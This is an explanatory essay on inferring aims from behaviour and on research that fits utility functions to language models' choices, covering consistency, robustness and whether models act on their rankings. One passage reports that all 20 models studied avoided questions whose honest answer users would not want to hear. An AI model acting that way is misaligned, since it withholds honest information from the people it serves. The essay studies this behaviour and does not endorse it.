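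| Policy and goal | World-model | Questioning the policy |

When we watch people or animals, we usually know only the policy, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the left-or-right case. Suppose a visitor always presses the left button on a drinks machine. The left button gives tea and the right one gives coffee. Two explanations fit:

| What he wants | What he thinks the left button gives | What he presses |
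|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | Left |
| Coffee | Coffee | Left |

When we conclude that a visitor wants tea because he keeps pressing the left button, we assume that he learns from his mistakes, which we haven't observed. We might expect a visitor who does learn, and who wanted coffee, to notice his mistake and press the other button next time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They suppose the observer knows the environment and can predict everything the person will do. They describe the person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*).

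Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce that policy anyway. More troublingly, the planner might always choose whatever the reward function ranks lowest. The visitor may like tea and choose the best drink available, or he may hate tea and always choose the worst. An assistant that accepted the wrong explanation would bring him what he hates. Watching him in more situations doesn't help, because the two explanations predict the same choice in every one.

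Preferring simpler explanations gives us little reason to reject the reversed one, in which a man always seeks out what he hates, however far-fetched it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs. A planner that ignores the reward function is simpler still, because describing it takes little more than describing the policy.

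A realistic account of a person has to include a lot of detail, such as the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours explanations in which the person has no aim, or in which the aim is to do whatever the person does, as with Grace's twitching creature.

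Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are about as short as any, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are much longer. The complexity of human biases and the lack of an accepted method for separating a person's aims from their mistakes support this conjecture.

People nonetheless infer one another's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. The assumptions are not universal, since Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

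Several assumptions make it possible to infer an aim:

- **The agent chooses optimally.** If the observer knows the environment and can watch the agent in enough different ones, its choices determine the reward function apart from its zero and scale.
- **The agent's mistakes are random.** Many methods assume that it chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*V*</sup>, where *V* is the option's value. If the visitor takes tea 73 times in 100 and coffee 27 times, tea is worth log(73/27), or about 1 unit, more to him.
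- **The agent has specific biases.** Some researchers assume that people plan only a few steps ahead, or discount the future in a particular way, and estimate the size of the bias together with the preferences.

Each of these can give a precise answer that is wrong. Suppose someone trying to give up biscuits still takes one out of habit nine days in ten. If we assume their mistakes are random, we will conclude that they value having a biscuit 2.2 units more than going without. We would make the same error about the rats that pressed out of habit. Asking the person what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because the answer is also behaviour. To accept it as true, we have to assume the person is honest and knows what they want.

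## Language models asked to rank outcomes

Asking an agent what it wants only produces more behaviour to interpret, but a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) will answer many thousands of such questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such answers to look for utility functions in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

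They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they compared only some of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes they had seldom compared.

### From choice frequencies to utilities

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then Φ(*d*/*s*), where *d* = μ(*x*) − μ(*y*), *s* = √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)), and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. They fit the means and variances to the observed choices.

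Suppose a language model chooses a kayak over ten dollars in 16 answers out of 20, and a horse over the kayak in 14 out of 20. For simplicity, let every variance be 0.5, so that *s* is 1. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.8 and Φ(0.52) is 0.7, setting the utility of ten dollars to 0 gives the kayak a utility of 0.84 and the horse 1.37. Φ(1.37) is 0.91, so the language model should choose the horse over ten dollars in about 18 answers out of 20.

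If the model had chosen the horse only 12 times, no three utilities would match all the frequencies. A least-squares fit would give the kayak 0.47 and the horse 0.62, which would still predict the more frequent choice in every pair. Mazeika and colleagues measure fit by how often the utilities predict the more frequent choice in pairs left out of the fitting. A high score shows a stable order but reveals less about the strength of each preference.

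They also measured completeness by how decisively a language model chose across different versions of a question, and transitivity by how often its choices among three outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, but the largest language models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Decisiveness and fit both rose with a language model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

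Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer language models and outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of language model and topic. For the small Qwen3.5 9B the figure was 93.6 per cent, so by then even a small language model could give a consistent ranking.

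### Gambles, means and internal activity

Three further tests check whether the utilities behave like those of an agent with a world-model. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues added gambles to the list of outcomes. An even chance of ten dollars or the horse should have a utility of 0.68, so the language model should choose it over the kayak about 44 per cent of the time. This test is demanding because the utilities come from how consistently the language model chooses, which doesn't guarantee that they will also work for gambles. The average error was smaller for more capable language models.

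The error also fell as MMLU scores rose when the language model had to supply the probabilities itself (correlation −0.68). For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be an average over the possible candidates, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. This is closer to a test of a world-model, though a language model might also rate the general statement like the specific ones just because the wording is similar.

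The second test checks whether language models value means for the ends they lead to. It uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. For example, suppose promotion is worth 1 and being passed over is worth −1, and hard work leads to promotion 70 per cent of the time and slacking 20 per cent. Hard work should then be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and slacking 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Larger language models had utilities that fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. But a language model could also rate hard work highly because it learned from its training text that people approve of it, without working out where it leads.

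In the third test, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a language model's internal activations, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations therefore contain information about utility, but the model may not use it to choose.

### Wording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when they varied how they asked the questions. They asked in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long extracts from software projects. These tests bear on critics' objection that the answers depend on how the question is put.

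The order of the options still mattered in close choices. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose 10,000 dollars over the car and the car over 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as a way for the language model to express indifference when it has to choose, and found that averaging the two orders greatly improved the fit.

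A bias toward one letter would produce the same pattern. Suppose the language model values the car at 2.2 and the 3,000 dollars at 2.0, and the letter A adds 0.5 to whichever option it labels. The model will answer "A" in both orders even though it slightly prefers the car, and averaging the two answers will record this as indifference.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, distinguish between choosing coherently based on what the options contain and being unaffected by features that shouldn't matter. They gave 12 language models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a level of risk. Choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected investments with both lower returns and higher risk. Their rankings of the options were also fairly stable, but irrelevant features could change the strength of their preferences.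 Moving an option to a different place in the menu could change its value, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Strength of preference matters when an outcome is uncertain, as in the left-or-right case, and for the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting the utility of saving *N* people with a curve of the form *a* log *N* + *b*. If *a* is 0.5 for both countries and *b* is 1.15 higher for Japan, the rate is *e*<sup>1.15/0.5</sup>, or about 10. If a change of context reduced the gap in *b* to 0.8, the rate would fall to about 5. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a language model's ranking of countries does change with its deployment setting.

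The results also depend on how the models are asked. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that language models gave gains more weight than equal losses when they rated outcomes one at a time. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between outcomes.

### Whether the ranking extends to new cases

A forced choice might also create a preference that the language model didn't have before. The low rate of cycles is partial evidence against this, since random answers would form many more. But a ranking can be consistent without expressing any concern for the outcomes. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would have no cycles, and its choices would be easy to predict.

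*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore varied the outcomes themselves. It took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and added three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven steps. Every step was compared with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a language model prefers a small improvement over an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer a larger improvement of the same kind over that outcome. A ladder passes against a given outcome if the language model chooses each step at least as often as the steps below it.

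| Language model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. When language models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could therefore recognise an improvement, but often failed to take it into account in other comparisons.

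A ladder fails if it has a single small dip, even if the language model mostly responds in the right direction. But a flat line passes, so a language model can score well when its responses don't change from step to step. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and also unusually flat lines, which makes its score hard to interpret.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Yet Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) compared 20 language models in *AI Revealed Preferences* and found fewer preference cycles in the more capable ones. The two results are compatible, because a language model can rank a fixed list without cycles and still respond erratically when an item on the list changes.

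Language models also give inconsistent answers about other people's preferences. If a language model estimates that someone would pay 50 dollars for one item and 30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would accept 20 dollars to swap the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such estimates.

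### From ranking to action

A ranking matters more if the language model acts on it. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether they chose the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These answers are still stated preferences, so they don't show whether the models would act on their rankings.

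Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked models to write competition entries: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | First kind of entry won |
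|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the language models' work, even when that outcome was saving a thousand lives. The models could do better work, since they did so when directly instructed to.

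The language models may not have believed the offer. Suppose saving a thousand people is worth 100 units, extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1, and the language model thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sponsor is real. The extra effort is then worth only 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01 units. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure these beliefs. The harmful outcomes did affect the writing, so the language models weren't ignoring the stakes. However, training to avoid harmful requests could explain this effect even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real.

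Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of imaginary rewards by making language models do the tasks they chose. Many models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. They usually preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when given a free choice. These preferences affect what a language model does next, but they concern its own output, so it needs to know very little about the rest of the world to have them.

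Language models can favour different values when they act than when they answer questions. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built 4,335 tasks in which a language model uses software tools and has to favour one of two conflicting values. They gave four language models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and the two formats produced markedly different profiles of values. Across 14 language models, the results also varied with the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools.

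This makes it risky to predict an agent's behavior from a questionnaire, but it doesn't show which format reveals the agent's real values. The tasks are designed to hide the conflict, so a language model may fail to detect that a value is at stake. Another language model scores the actions, which adds a further source of error.

### Changing what an outcome leads to

An experimenter could test whether a language model's ranking depends on the consequences the model represents by changing what it believes an outcome leads to, much as psychologists changed the link between a lever and food. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to cheap electricity and −1 to a flood, and believes that a new dam will bring one or the other. If it puts the chance of electricity at 0.9, the dam's utility should be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The experimenter then gives the model convincing evidence that the chance is only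 0.3, without calling the dam good or bad. The dam's utility should fall to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while the utilities of electricity, floods and unrelated outcomes stay the same. If the model controls a budget, it should also stop funding the dam.

No published study appears to have persuaded a language model that unrealistic probabilities were true and then asked it for a new fitted ranking of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues compared rankings with realistic and unrealistic probabilities, but they don't report doing this.

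In the closest test, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the answers, they estimated how bad each language model considered a false alarm, a missed condition and a deferral. Suppose a language model assigns these losses of 1, 4 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.3, diagnosing the condition has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out 1.2, so the language model should defer. If it learns that the probability is 0.6, diagnosing has an expected loss of only 0.4, so it should diagnose.

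When Yamin and colleagues gave the language models the true probabilities, the models' decisions became more consistent, matching a single set of costs in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, up from 61 to 82 per cent. But the costs had changed, because the models now acted as if deferring were worse. Predictions of the improvement that changed only the beliefs and kept the old costs had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). With the new costs the correlation was 0.75, partly because the researchers estimated those costs from the same decisions.

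The costs shifted even when Yamin and colleagues gave a language model its own earlier estimate, which should have added no new information. Simply mentioning a probability therefore seems to change how language models choose. The dam experiment would need a control group that is given the old probability again.

Other researchers have changed beliefs inside the network, though none of them tested a ranking of outcomes:

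- *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened the internal trace of a belief that a language model had considered but not adopted. The final decision moved in the intended direction more often than chance.
- *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserted new beliefs into two language models trained in different ways. One partly changed its recommendations to match, but the other matched only 52 per cent of the time, close to chance.

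An outcome can also come to seem better or worse without any change in beliefs about its effects. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) added a positive or negative pattern to a language model's internal activity while it dealt with one of two meaningless "zones". They then removed the pattern and let the model choose a zone. In seven open-weight models, the choice followed the earlier pattern, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was almost absent in a model that had completed only the first stage of training. The experiment resembles spoiling a rat's food. It shows that later choices can depend on an internal value that appears nowhere in the text. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a similar experiment in a maze, with the good and bad patterns swapped halfway through, but does not report running it.

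A language model may not act on a relevant belief that it holds. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to walk into it.

Okcu and colleagues then compared two ways to redirect the language model. When they replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from a different situation, it gave the action suited to that other situation a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original action only 0.13 to 0.17. When they instead added a pattern associated with an action to its internal activity, it took that action 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than with a random pattern of the same size. They warn that other internal edits might work better. They also had to estimate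 the language model's values from its moves. After it had reasoned, those estimates predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess among the four directions. Poor estimates of what the language model was trying to reach may therefore explain some of the gap they measured between its beliefs and its actions.
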